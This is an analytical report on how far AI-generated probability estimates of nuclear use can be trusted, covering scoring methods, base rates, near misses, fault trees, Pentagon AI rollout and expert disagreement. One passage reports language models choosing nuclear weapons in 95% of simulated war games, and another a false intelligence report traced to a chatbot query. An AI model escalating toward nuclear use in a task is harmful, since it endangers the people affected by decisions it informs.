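# AI-Generated Probability Estimates for Nuclear Scenarios: Limits of Reliability and Limits on Use

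## What is an AI-generated nuclear probability estimate, and who might use one?

An AI-generated nuclear probability estimate is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that a language model or other automated tool gives for the chance of some nuclear event. A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in words. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all run on language models. For example, an analyst following a standoff in the Taiwan Strait might ask a tool for the chance that the crisis leads to the use of nuclear weapons within 30 days, and the tool might return "3%" with a paragraph of reasons.

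That figure has no definite meaning until she specifies the event, the period, the conditions and the information date. The event here is nuclear use, meaning the detonation of a nuclear weapon in a conflict or crisis. This excludes a routine test, a raised alert and a conventional strike on a nuclear power station, any of which a loosely worded question might include. It includes a nuclear warning shot over open sea, which another analyst might not count.

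The same percentage can describe very different risks depending on the period it covers. If the danger stays constant, a 3% chance every 30 days compounds to about 31% over a year, while a 3% chance over a whole year is roughly 0.25% for each 30 days. Someone who repeats the number without the period can be off by a factor of ten.

Leaving out a condition can be just as misleading. Suppose the standoff has a 10% chance of becoming a conventional war, and such a war would have a 30% chance of going nuclear. If we ignore nuclear use without a war first, the overall chance of nuclear use is 10% times 30%, or 3%. The 30% is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of one event given that another has happened. An analyst who asks about "a war over Taiwan" should get 30%, and one who asks about the current crisis should get 3%, but both may well label their figure "chance of nuclear use" on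 the slide.

The information date is the date of the tool's most recent data. For a language model with no access to the news, that is the end of its training text, which may predate the standoff. In that case, the 3% describes Taiwan crises in general and is not based on this week's events.

### What the percentage means and how to score it

When an insurer estimates a 3% chance of a burst pipe, the figure is based on records from thousands of houses. An estimate for nuclear use has no comparable basis, since no state has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We’re all going to die?*, distinguishes risk, where past cases supply a known distribution, from uncertainty, where there are no cases to build one from. He was writing about the odds that AI destroys humanity, but the distinction also applies to nuclear use. A percentage given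 under uncertainty expresses someone's degree of confidence, so readers are mistaken to treat it like lottery odds.

Subjective estimates can still be good. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, and then adjust for what is unusual about the current case. The comparable cases they choose are called the reference class. For the Taiwan standoff, it could be every crisis that involved a nuclear-armed state, only crises between two such states, or only those in which the two sides had already fired on each other. Narrower classes resemble the current case more closely but contain fewer examples. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, counts at least three nuclear crises between India and Pakistan, but three cases are too few to show whether the probability is 3% or 0.3%.

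Checking a forecaster means comparing many stated probabilities with what happened. Calibration is agreement between the two: events given 10% should happen about one time in ten. The usual summary measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Say a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on Monday, 20% on Tuesday and 60% on Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday. Her squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, which average to about 0.14. That is better than if she had said 50% every day, which would score 0.25 whatever the weather.

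The Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster distinguishes cases where the event will happen from cases where it won't, which calibration alone does not measure. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Over time, she scores 0.21. A forecaster who is also well calibrated but can tell wet days from dry ones will get a lower score, which is better.

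If 30 days pass without a detonation in the Taiwan question, the 3% forecast scores 0.0009 on this measure. A forecast of 0.3% would score 0.000009, and one of 10% would score 0.01. All three scores look excellent, although the highest forecast is more than thirty times the lowest. Telling the forecasts apart would take a very long run of cases. If the true chance were 3% per crisis, it would take 99 comparable crises before the probability of seeing no nuclear use in any of them fell below 5%. The scoring method works for rare events, but there are too few outcomes to apply it to.

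### Four kinds of tool

The simplest method is to ask a language model directly. The analyst types a question and gets a percentage, which the model generates from patterns in its training text and whatever she included in the question. This costs almost nothing, requires no custom tool, and can be used for any event she can describe.

A more elaborate system lets the model search the news. Software turns the question into search queries, collects articles, gives the model the relevant parts and asks for a probability, often several times or from several models. It then combines the answers. Searching brings the information up to date and combining reduces some of the variation between runs, but the estimate then also depends on the designer's choices. If five runs return 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 8%, the analyst sees 3% if the designer chose the mean and 2% if the designer chose the median.

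Statistical conflict-forecasting models instead use event data, which are coded records of who did what to whom, where and when. The modeller looks for relationships between earlier conditions, such as recent clashes or troop deployments, and later violence, then applies those relationships to current conditions. There are plenty of ordinary armed conflicts to fit and test a model against but almost no cases of nuclear use, so these models can at best estimate the chance of a war. Someone must then estimate the probability of nuclear use given a war by other means, and that estimate may be little better than a guess even when the estimate for war is sound.

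The last kind of tool counts outcomes in simulated crises. Leo Keay describes one such project in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. He gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and wargaming material, and has it weigh escalation against restraint at each decision. One of his scenarios is a US–China conflict over Taiwan in 2030. He repeats the simulation hundreds of times under varying conditions to produce a distribution of outcomes, which anyone could use to calculate the share of runs that ended in nuclear use. Keay describes his goal as exploration and does not want the results read as a forecast.

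Press reports tend to lead with the share of games that involved nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of 21 games that Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran between three language models. That percentage describes those 21 games, with their particular rules and players. Applying it to real crises requires a further argument that the games resemble them, and people may skip that step without noticing. The Irregular Warfare Center warns that if a pre-emptive strike comes out as the best move in six out of ten runs of a simulation, the planners who ran it will carry that number into their assessments of real threats.

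### What falls outside the term

Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons often fail to distinguish AI-generated probability estimates from missile-warning systems, which also inform nuclear decisions. Existing early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). They assess whether a missile is currently in the air and where it is heading, and engineers can check them against real test flights and space launches. The analyst wants to know what political leaders will do over the next month, and she has no equivalent of a test flight to check an estimate against.

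Other systems recommend actions. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command and control for the British foreign ministry, notes that machine learning can now sift large amounts of data and propose courses of action. The US military has launched a similar project. According to the press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the current name of the US Defense Department), AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, but people will still choose the targets. The press release doesn't mention nuclear weapons or probabilities of escalation.

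A system that recommends actions may still contain a probability estimate, because ranking options usually requires some view of how the adversary will respond. Users who never see that estimate are less likely to ask where it came from than users who are shown a figure such as "3%".

### Operational use

Whether an unreliable estimate does harm depends mostly on how people use it. Operational use means letting an estimate affect alert levels, force movements, targeting, contingency plans or crisis messages. Other uses include teaching, as when a lecturer puts the analyst's 3% on a slide; research, as when a scholar asks forty models the same question to see how far they disagree; and long-range risk assessment, as when a foundation wants a rough annual figure to help divide its budget between nuclear war and pandemics. If the same 3% helps persuade a commander to disperse bombers, the use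 is operational, even if a university produced the figure and nobody intended him to use it.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions of nuclear command and control, and they show where an estimate might enter:

- force management, which covers the training, deployment and upkeep of nuclear forces
- planning for the employment of nuclear weapons
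- situation monitoring, which includes the assessment of forces, possible targets and events of interest around the world
- decision-making, the review and consultation that precede any use
- force direction, which carries the decisions out

AI-generated estimates would probably enter operational use most easily through situation monitoring, because a percentage in a daily crisis summary looks like one more piece of information and commits nobody to anything. Planners and decision-makers read those summaries, so the estimate could still influence their decisions. Operational use, as defined above, also extends beyond the five functions to conventional forces and diplomatic messages. For example, moving a carrier group because of an inflated estimate can worsen a crisis even if no nuclear plan is involved.

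Some cases are hard to classify. A war game run for research may shape a contingency plan two years later, when few people will remember where the numbers came from. The sensible test is whether the plan would have been different without the estimate, but often no one will know.

### Who has the tools

Almost anyone working for the US military could now ask a language model the analyst's question. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a secure platform for commercial language models, and put it on the desktops of all military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform. The Pentagon announced on 31 August 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*).

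Use grew quickly. The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it had 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). The department's own figure at the end of August was 1.7 million, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher count in September. Some of these figures may count everyone who has ever logged in and others only people active in a given week, but the upward trend is clear enough.

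Most of this is unrelated to nuclear weapons. ChatGPT and Grok on the platform may handle sensitive but unclassified information. A person familiar with military uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most of the department's work is routine paperwork in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting.

In an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. He also set up seven priority projects. GenAI.mil is meant to give three million staff access to the leading models at all classification levels. Agent Network covers work from campaign planning to strikes, and Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation. Project Grant is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". It is unclear from the public text whether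 that involves estimating how likely an adversary is to escalate.

In the memorandum, Hegseth instructs that the newest models be available to the military within 30 days of their public release. That pace makes sense for drafting contracts, but it makes the reliability of probability estimates hard to judge. A calibration record applies only to the model that produced it, and building one takes months or years of questions with known outcomes. If models are replaced that quickly, the analyst would usually be working with one that has no record yet.

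Oversight has moved more slowly. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April.

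Brief searches of public sources found no government that acknowledges using AI-generated nuclear probabilities. This is only weak evidence that none does, since such work would probably be secret. The most similar public project may be ROMANCER, a model of nuclear escalation risk from RAND, an American research organisation. It focuses on how leaders think and feel in a crisis. RAND says the model is meant to aid US planning and decision-making, but was not designed to predict what specific leaders will do or how specific scenarios will end.

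AI-generated estimates are more likely to come into use outside a formal programme than through one. Payne told Axios that language models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Such use can be informal. According to CNN's sources, as relayed by the Hindustan Times, the false intelligence report of spring 2026 about a Chinese ship's cargo began with one analyst's query to a chatbot.

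Some people also want the practice made deliberate. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* proposes that commanders in an acute crisis consult an AI model of enemy reactions as one input among others, while humans keep all authority over targets and courses of action. It argues that if AI can predict an adversary's response better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Testing whether AI can do this requires a record of past cases.

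## What data on nuclear use exist, and what is missing?

The United States dropped two nuclear weapons on Japan in August 1945, and a few later crises came close to nuclear use. The best known is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union almost went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Anyone who estimates the chance of nuclear use, with or without a language model, has to work from one war, those few crises and the decades since 1945 in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war.

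### What 80 years without nuclear use can support

There was no nuclear use in the 80 years from 1946 through 2025. Statisticians can estimate a yearly probability from such a record in several ways. The methods below all assume that each year has the same unknown probability p of nuclear use, independent of other years.

One way is to ask how large p could be before the clean run became surprising. The chance of 80 clean years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 80 times. Setting that to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

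(1 − p)^80 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.7% a year

This is an upper bound, and much smaller values fit the record better. We would see 80 years without nuclear use about 45% of the time if p were 1%, and about 92% of the time if p were 0.1%.

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a single estimate instead. It starts by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, then adjusts for what happened:

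(events + 1) / (years + 2) = 1/82 ≈ 1.2% a year

The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting assumption, or prior, which puts more weight on values of p close to 0 or 1:

(events + 0.5) / (years + 1) = 0.5/81 ≈ 0.6% a year

Both estimates use the same 80 years, yet one is about twice the other. Laplace's rule amounts to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with nuclear use and one without. The Jeffreys prior adds half of each. Since the real record contains no events, the numerator comes entirely from the imaginary years, and halving it roughly halves the estimate. A more optimistic starting assumption, equivalent to one nuclear use in a thousand imaginary years, would give 1/1,080, or 0.09%. Including 1945 would put one event in 81 years, and Laplace's rule would then give 2/83, or 2.4%. The record from 1946 to 2025 can't settle which of these starting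 points is better.

The analyst with the Taiwan question has less data to work with, because she needs a probability for a crisis and there have been far fewer crises than years. The table applies the same formulas to five comparable crises without nuclear use, and then to only one.

| Method | 80 clean years (chance per year) | 5 clean crises (chance per crisis) | 1 clean crisis (chance per crisis) |
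|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 3.7% | 45% | 95% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 14% | 33% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 8% | 25% |

The count alone can't rule out the figures in the right-hand column. Most people would find them far too high for a typical standoff, and may well be right, but they would be relying on what they know about crises.

### Why one year is not like another

The coin comparison assumes, implausibly, that the danger is the same every year and that one year's events don't affect the next. In a chapter of Scouras's *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021), Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, says he thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. That would make the month about eighty times as dangerous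 as the average one.

The risk in one year also depends on what happened in earlier years. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline so that their leaders could communicate quickly, which presumably made later crises a little safer. A bad year can also raise later risk by leaving behind grievances, new weapons and forces on higher alert.

Hellman knows this but uses a constant rate because nobody can predict when the next dangerous month will come, which is a fair reason when estimating a long-run average. Even if the risk varies from year to year, 3.7% remains a valid upper bound on the average yearly risk from 1946 to 2025, provided the years are independent. That bound does not apply to 2027, and it applies even less to the 30 days of a standoff that has already begun.

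### Near misses

Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, so researchers turn to near misses, which are incidents that might have led to a nuclear detonation but did not. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) compiled 60 incidents for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and believed the list was perhaps the largest of its kind available. One entry is the Second World War, and the other 59 did not end in nuclear war.

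It isn't obvious what belongs on such a list. In 1982, for example, Britain sent two aircraft carriers to the Falklands War with nuclear depth charges on board because unloading them would have delayed the fleet. The 60 incidents include both this and the Cuban missile crisis, and a model that only counts entries would give them equal weight.

Sometimes the facts are in doubt. In one account of the Cuban missile crisis, Valentin Savitsky, the captain of a Soviet submarine under attack by American depth charges, ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In another, Arkhipov helped calm him down, but the submarine was never close to firing. Hellman suggests that, if the first account is right, a launch probability of around 25% would not be unreasonable, since one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. Under the second account,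 the probability was close to zero.

Baum and colleagues report similar problems with other entries. According to early reports, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, authorised the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons around the time of the 1973 war with Egypt and Syria. According to later testimony, she rejected her defence minister's proposal to demonstrate Israel's nuclear capability. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, the Soviet Union sent a submarine, probably nuclear-powered, to the Bay of Bengal. Later reports that it carried nuclear weapons seem to come from a misunderstanding of the phrase "nuclear submarine".

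Historians who agree on the facts can still disagree about how close an incident came to nuclear use. Baum and colleagues cite one study from 2014 that found many close calls and another from 2017 that found none since 1945. Participants' estimates are no more reliable. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100.

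The number of near misses adds almost nothing to an estimate without a judgement of how close each one came to nuclear war. If 59 incidents passed without nuclear war, the same reasoning as before gives a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the average chance per incident. The incidents happened over roughly 72 years, so that bound works out at about 4.1% a year. Ignoring the incidents and counting 72 years without nuclear war gives the same figure. A longer list would lower the bound per incident but raise the number of incidents per year, and the two changes would cancel. A narrower range requires a judgement about which incidents were nearly catastrophic, and historians disagree about that.

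### What governments keep secret

Governments decide which incidents the public hears about and when. The Soviet Union had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba in 1962 to repel an American invasion, but this became public only in 1992. The story of the nuclear torpedo came out in 2002. A careful historian writing in 1991 would have known neither fact, and could have treated the invasion that America's military chiefs recommended as a conventional operation. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later said that Soviet forces would almost certainly have used nuclear weapons against it.

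Some countries also release more records than others. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a relatively large share of the incidents involving the United States, which is comparatively open and well studied. The concentration of incidents around American forces in their list may therefore partly reflect open archives rather than greater danger. For the Taiwan question, the missing Chinese incidents may matter most, and we cannot tell how many there are.

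### What leaders would do

Even complete archives would not show what a leader will do next week. Baum and colleagues describe the decision to launch a nuclear attack with two quantities. A state's *inclination* is how much it wants to launch at a given moment, and its *threshold* is how strong that inclination must be before it does. Outsiders know neither, so at best they can give each a range of likely values and estimate how often inclination would exceed the threshold. The estimate normally depends on the extreme ends of both ranges, such as an unusually frightened leader with an unusually low threshold, and we know least about these cases.

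Leaders may not know their own thresholds either. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the United States would attack the site that fired it. Four days later a missile shot one down, killing the pilot, but Kennedy did not order the attack. An analyst with a perfect transcript of the first meeting would have confidently forecast an attack and been wrong. Kennedy had also initially favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and his staff prepared a speech announcing that the strikes had taken place.

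States also have reasons to hide their thresholds for nuclear use. In a 1995 paper on deterrence, US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, argued that "it hurts to portray ourselves as too fully rational and cool-headed", because deterrence depends on an adversary's fear. Public statements about nuclear use are partly meant to influence an opponent, so they are poor evidence of what a government would do.

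### A changing world with surviving observers

The further back we extend the record, the less the added years resemble the present. In 1945 the United States used nuclear weapons it had developed during the same war, and no other country had any, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. By the 1950s there were two nuclear rivals, and now there are several. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2023) reported that the world's stockpile had fallen by more than 80% from its Cold War peak, to about 13,000 weapons. It also reported that in 2021 US intelligence expected China to at least double its stockpile within a decade.

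Some of these changes directly affect the Taiwan case. China, like other countries, has missiles and command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The National Academies committee explained that an American attack on missiles threatening U.S. ships might look to Beijing like the start of an attempt to destroy China's nuclear forces. The Cuban crisis provides little evidence about how often that mistake would happen.

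Other changes have lowered the risk. After a series of accidents, the United States had stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air by the end of the 1960s. It also improved the safety design of its weapons. The National Academies committee could not say whether overall risk was rising or falling. Statisticians can give recent years more weight to allow for change, but that leaves them with an even shorter record.

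The record is also subject to survivor bias, or observer selection. If any nuclear war would kill everyone who might later study the record, then anyone alive to study it would see no nuclear war, whatever the true risk had been. The chance of 80 years without nuclear war is 92% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, but only about 9% if it is 3%. Normally, that difference would make 80 such years good evidence for the lower figure, but the evidence is weaker if a war would have left no observers. Baum and colleagues take this as a reason to think the risk is higher than the historical frequency suggests.

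Survivor bias applies fully only to wars that would leave no survivors. A nuclear warning shot at sea, or an exchange of a few weapons between India and Pakistan, would leave billions of people to record it, so the absence of such events since 1945 is ordinary evidence about limited use. Survivor bias is a larger problem for estimates of all-out war, and there is no agreement on how much to correct for it.

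### Building an estimate from steps

Engineers face a milder version of this problem when they assess a machine that has never failed. Their answer is to break the failure into steps, some of which have happened. In a 2008 paper, Hellman did this for a war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. Baum and colleagues write his equation as:

yearly rate of full-scale war = λ × P1 × P2 × P3

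Here λ is the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, which he put at 0.06. P1 is the chance that one of them becomes a crisis (0.33), P2 is the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P3 is the chance that this use grows into full-scale war. He had no historical data for P2 and P3, so he used a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for each. Multiplying the four terms gives a probability of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range. Leaving out P3 gives the probability of any nuclear use by this route, which is between 0.2% and 1% a year.

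The two inputs drawn from history are uncertain. Hellman had three possible starting events: the Cuban missile crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new naval blockade of Cuba, and NATO's plans for missile defence in Eastern Europe. Only the first became a full crisis. Multiplying the two inputs, 0.06 and 0.33, gives 0.02, or one crisis in fifty years, so the historical half of the model rests on a single case. Baum and colleagues point out that with slightly different luck there might have been one starting event or five, and say that Hellman should arguably have used ranges for these inputs too.

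Hellman's 2021 chapter reaches a figure of about 1% a year more simply, by ruling out 10% and 0.1%. He argues that 10% is too high because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence. He thinks 0.1% is too low because it implies that current policies could run for about a thousand years before disaster became likely. At one major crisis every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in that time, and he doubts that the world would survive them all. By 1%, he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%.

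The argument against 10% is strong, since a yearly risk that high would produce 66 years without nuclear war only about once in a thousand tries. The argument against 0.1% depends on how dangerous a major crisis is. Surviving fifteen of them is almost impossible if Kennedy's lower figure of one in three is right, but if the risk is Bundy's one in 100, the world would get through all fifteen about 86% of the time and 0.1% could not be ruled out. Hellman has good reasons to side with Kennedy, including the weapons in Cuba that neither man knew about. Still, his estimate, like the near-miss data, rests on a judgement of how close crises came to nuclear war.

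Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that traces an outcome back to the sequences of events that could cause it. It has 14 scenarios in two branches. In the six scenarios of the first branch, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first on purpose. The strike follows a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis, each of which can escalate intentionally or by accident. In the eight scenarios of the second branch, a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun and launches nuclear weapons in response. Four of these begin with a real explosion that was not an act of war, such as an accident or terrorism, and four with a false alarm.

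Each branch needs the rate of triggering events and the chance that a trigger leads to war. Baum and two colleagues, who had compiled perhaps the largest list of historical incidents available, estimate neither. They explain that the figures would currently require considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. A language model will usually give a percentage on request, though it has much the same public evidence to draw on.

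### How much can the steps recover?

Hellman replies to this caution that partial failures carry information even when the final disaster has never happened. His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. Then one of its tyres burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. A risk estimate based only on earlier crashes would have missed this danger. Concorde's tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a fuel tank, so the maintenance records already showed the first two steps towards disaster. Hellman argues that a proper risk assessment might well have led to the fleet being grounded.

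This is a good argument for studying near misses, but the comparison weakens towards the end of the chain, partly because leaders learn and adapt, unlike fuel tanks. Engineers could have used data from other aircraft to estimate the chance that leaking fuel catches fire. Hellman proposes estimating the step from crisis to nuclear use from cases in which non-nuclear deterrence failed, such as the start of the First World War, and from war games that ended badly. But the leaders of 1914 had no nuclear retaliation to fear, and players in a war game know that nobody will die.

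In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the same volume, Scouras notes that this kind of risk assessment has done best with engineered systems such as nuclear power plants and the space shuttle, and is much less mature where people can respond in ways that no one listed in advance. He still thinks that mapping the paths to nuclear use is worthwhile, even without probabilities, because it shows experts where they disagree. He also defends very wide ranges for the risk, because if experts can't narrow it down, that undermines any confident claim that it is low.

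Records of false alarms can help analysts estimate the early steps toward a mistaken nuclear launch, but not the president's final decision. In an earlier model by Barrett and colleagues, which Baum and colleagues adapt, an apparent missile attack passes through three stages in the American chain of command: a first conference that an alarm triggers automatically, a second that assesses the threat, and a third that brings in the president. With access to the records, analysts could count how many alarms reached each of the early stages. No alarm has ever led a president to launch, so the probability of that step remains a judgement. Analysts multiply the estimates for all the steps to calculate the yearly risk, so a tenfold uncertainty in that judgement makes the result at least tenfold uncertain, however well they know the others.

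The unknown step matters much less when comparing options. Suppose better sensors halve false alarms and change nothing later in the chain. The risk from that route also halves, whether one false alarm in a hundred or one in a million leads to a mistaken launch. The comparison would fail if officers came to trust the rarer alarms more, but researchers can investigate that specific possibility. Fault trees are therefore better for identifying which precautions help than for estimating total risk.

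### The National Academies studies

The most thorough official review of these methods is a National Academies study of how analysts assess the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The US Congress required the Pentagon to commission it in the defence authorisation act for 2020. The study committee did not produce its own estimate of these risks because that was outside its task.

In its 2023 report, the National Academies committee concluded that there is little direct evidence from which to estimate either probability. It identified seven kinds of path to nuclear war, including preventive attack, escalation, accident and misinformation, and warned that leaving any out leads to an underestimate. It also reviewed the available methods, from game theory to order-of-magnitude estimates like Hellman's, and found that different methods suit different questions. Because the analysis relies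 heavily on expert judgement, the committee advised decision-makers to find out where the information came from and what biases the experts might have. It considered the policy relevance of an overall risk figure "unclear", given the uncertainties. It suggested that comparisons between options may be more useful to decision-makers and easier to explain than absolute risks.

The second report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), looked at US government practice. The public version is abbreviated because the full text contains controlled information. The committee found plenty of analysis of narrow questions but very little of the overall risk of nuclear war. Officials commonly relied on their own judgement, informed by intelligence. But for long-standing oversight reasons, the intelligence agencies do not analyse how an adversary's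 choices interact with American plans. This is a serious gap for anyone forecasting a crisis, because what China does over Taiwan, for example, will depend partly on what the United States does.

One exception was Strategic Command's assessment of the "risk of strategic deterrence failure". Its analysts cover each nuclear-armed adversary and update their work daily, and the commander sends the defence secretary a weekly summary. He also briefed the president on it at least twice early in the war in Ukraine. The National Academies committee described the tool as qualitative and found that its official scope excludes minor conflicts, emerging technologies such as AI, and accidental launch. The committee recommended that Strategic Command share the tool more widely within the government so that other experts could examine and improve it.

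### What a language model adds, and what it lacks

A language model can help with the parts of the problem that depend on breadth. It is trained on far more writing about nuclear crises than any one analyst could read, including histories, memoirs, strategy papers, journalism and fiction. It can list paths to war that an analyst has overlooked, find parallels in the crises of 1969 or 1999, and identify conflicts between two accounts of the same submarine.

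Most of the gaps described above remain. A model that isn't connected to classified systems has no access to current secret reporting, and its information about past crises is limited to what governments and witnesses have made public. If the Pentagon succeeds in putting leading models on its secret networks, they could use intelligence that outsiders never see, but they would still have no data on what leaders will decide and no additional cases of nuclear use.

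The amount of text about an event is also a poor guide to how often such events happen. The thousands of accounts of the Cuban missile crisis all describe one event, and if most retellings of the torpedo story follow the dramatic version, the calmer account may get lost. Quiet weeks in which two nuclear states avoided a clash leave almost no text. Fiction makes this worse, since the plots of films such as *The Day After* depend on war breaking out. All this text about crises and wars could raise a model's estimate, while reassuring official statements about deterrence could lower it, and nobody can work out the net effect from the text alone.

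Published estimates are also part of the public record. If a model's estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war is "about 1%", the figure may reflect an independent weighing of the evidence or repeat Hellman's estimate. If it repeats Hellman's, the analyst should not count the two as separate sources.

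## How far do human experts agree on the risk of escalation?

Nuclear war has been too rare for anyone to score AI-generated estimates against outcomes, so they can only be checked against human judgement. The analyst with the Taiwan question can compare her tool's 3% with what people who study nuclear crises would say. The 3% is probably based partly on those experts' published estimates. Expert estimates are useful as a source and as a check only if they roughly agree. If they differ by a factor of a thousand, almost any figure the tool produces will be close to one of them.

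### The Carnegie workshops

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an attempt to measure how far experts agree. In 2024, researchers held three one-day workshops, on North Korea in Washington, on Russia in London and on China at Stanford. Each had twelve to fourteen participants, including nuclear policy experts, country specialists, skilled forecasters and a few psychologists. In all, 36 people took part. One came to two workshops and another to all three, so there were 39 sets of answers.

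Each group worked through four imaginary crises set in 2029. All began with 25 deaths, but they differed in who had died, who had struck first and whether the strike was deliberate. One North Korean scenario opened with Washington and Seoul announcing that they would prepare to deploy American nuclear warheads in South Korea.

The researchers then laid out an escalation ladder, which is an ordered list of steps from a minor clash to all-out nuclear war. Theirs had six thresholds:

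- Threshold 0: the opening crisis, with 25 dead
- Threshold 1: 100 more deaths
- Threshold 2: the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
- Threshold 3: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
- Threshold 4: the United States uses a nuclear weapon
- Threshold 5: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state

They counted any detonation outside a country's own territory as nuclear use, even a test in a remote place. A Russian test above the Kara Sea and a Russian strike on Kyiv would therefore both reach threshold 3. Most participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way for a conflict to go nuclear.

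For every scenario, each participant estimated five conditional probabilities of moving from one threshold to the next, from threshold 0 to threshold 1, from threshold 1 to threshold 2, and so on. Participants could also give probabilities for ten possible jumps, such as from the opening crisis straight to nuclear use. The estimates covered the whole crisis, however long it lasted. The groups discussed how each step might happen, but the researchers asked participants to keep their numbers private so that nobody would anchor on a colleague's figure.

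The answers varied enormously. In one China scenario, estimates of the probability of all-out war (threshold 5) differed by twenty orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100 billion billion. The Carnegie Endowment researchers illustrate this by imagining that the crisis happens once every second. An observer would wait an average of eleven seconds for an all-out nuclear war if one participant's estimate of about 9% were correct, and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe if another's were.

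Those are the two most extreme answers, so the researchers also compared the 85th percentile with the 15th. The gap was still many orders of magnitude, and it was wider for all-out war than for nuclear use in general. The researchers had hoped to find out whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with Russia or China, but the estimates were so scattered that no such comparison came close to statistical significance.

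### How differences multiply along the ladder

Part of the scatter is arithmetic. Suppose one expert gives every step a 10% chance and nobody skips a step. All-out war then has a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

A colleague who gives every step a probability of 1% arrives at 1 in 10 billion. The two experts differ by a factor of ten on each step and by a factor of 100,000 in the final probability. The table shows the same calculation for other values, and for nuclear use, which takes only three steps.

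| Chance at each step | Nuclear use (3 steps) | All-out war (5 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30% | 2.7% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |

These examples assume that someone who is optimistic about one step is optimistic about them all. If people's differences on each step were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and a typical gap of a factor of ten per step would grow to a factor of about 170 over five steps, rather than 100,000. The final spread therefore depends both on how far apart experts are at each step and on whether they have a consistent outlook across steps, such as a general belief that leaders back down.

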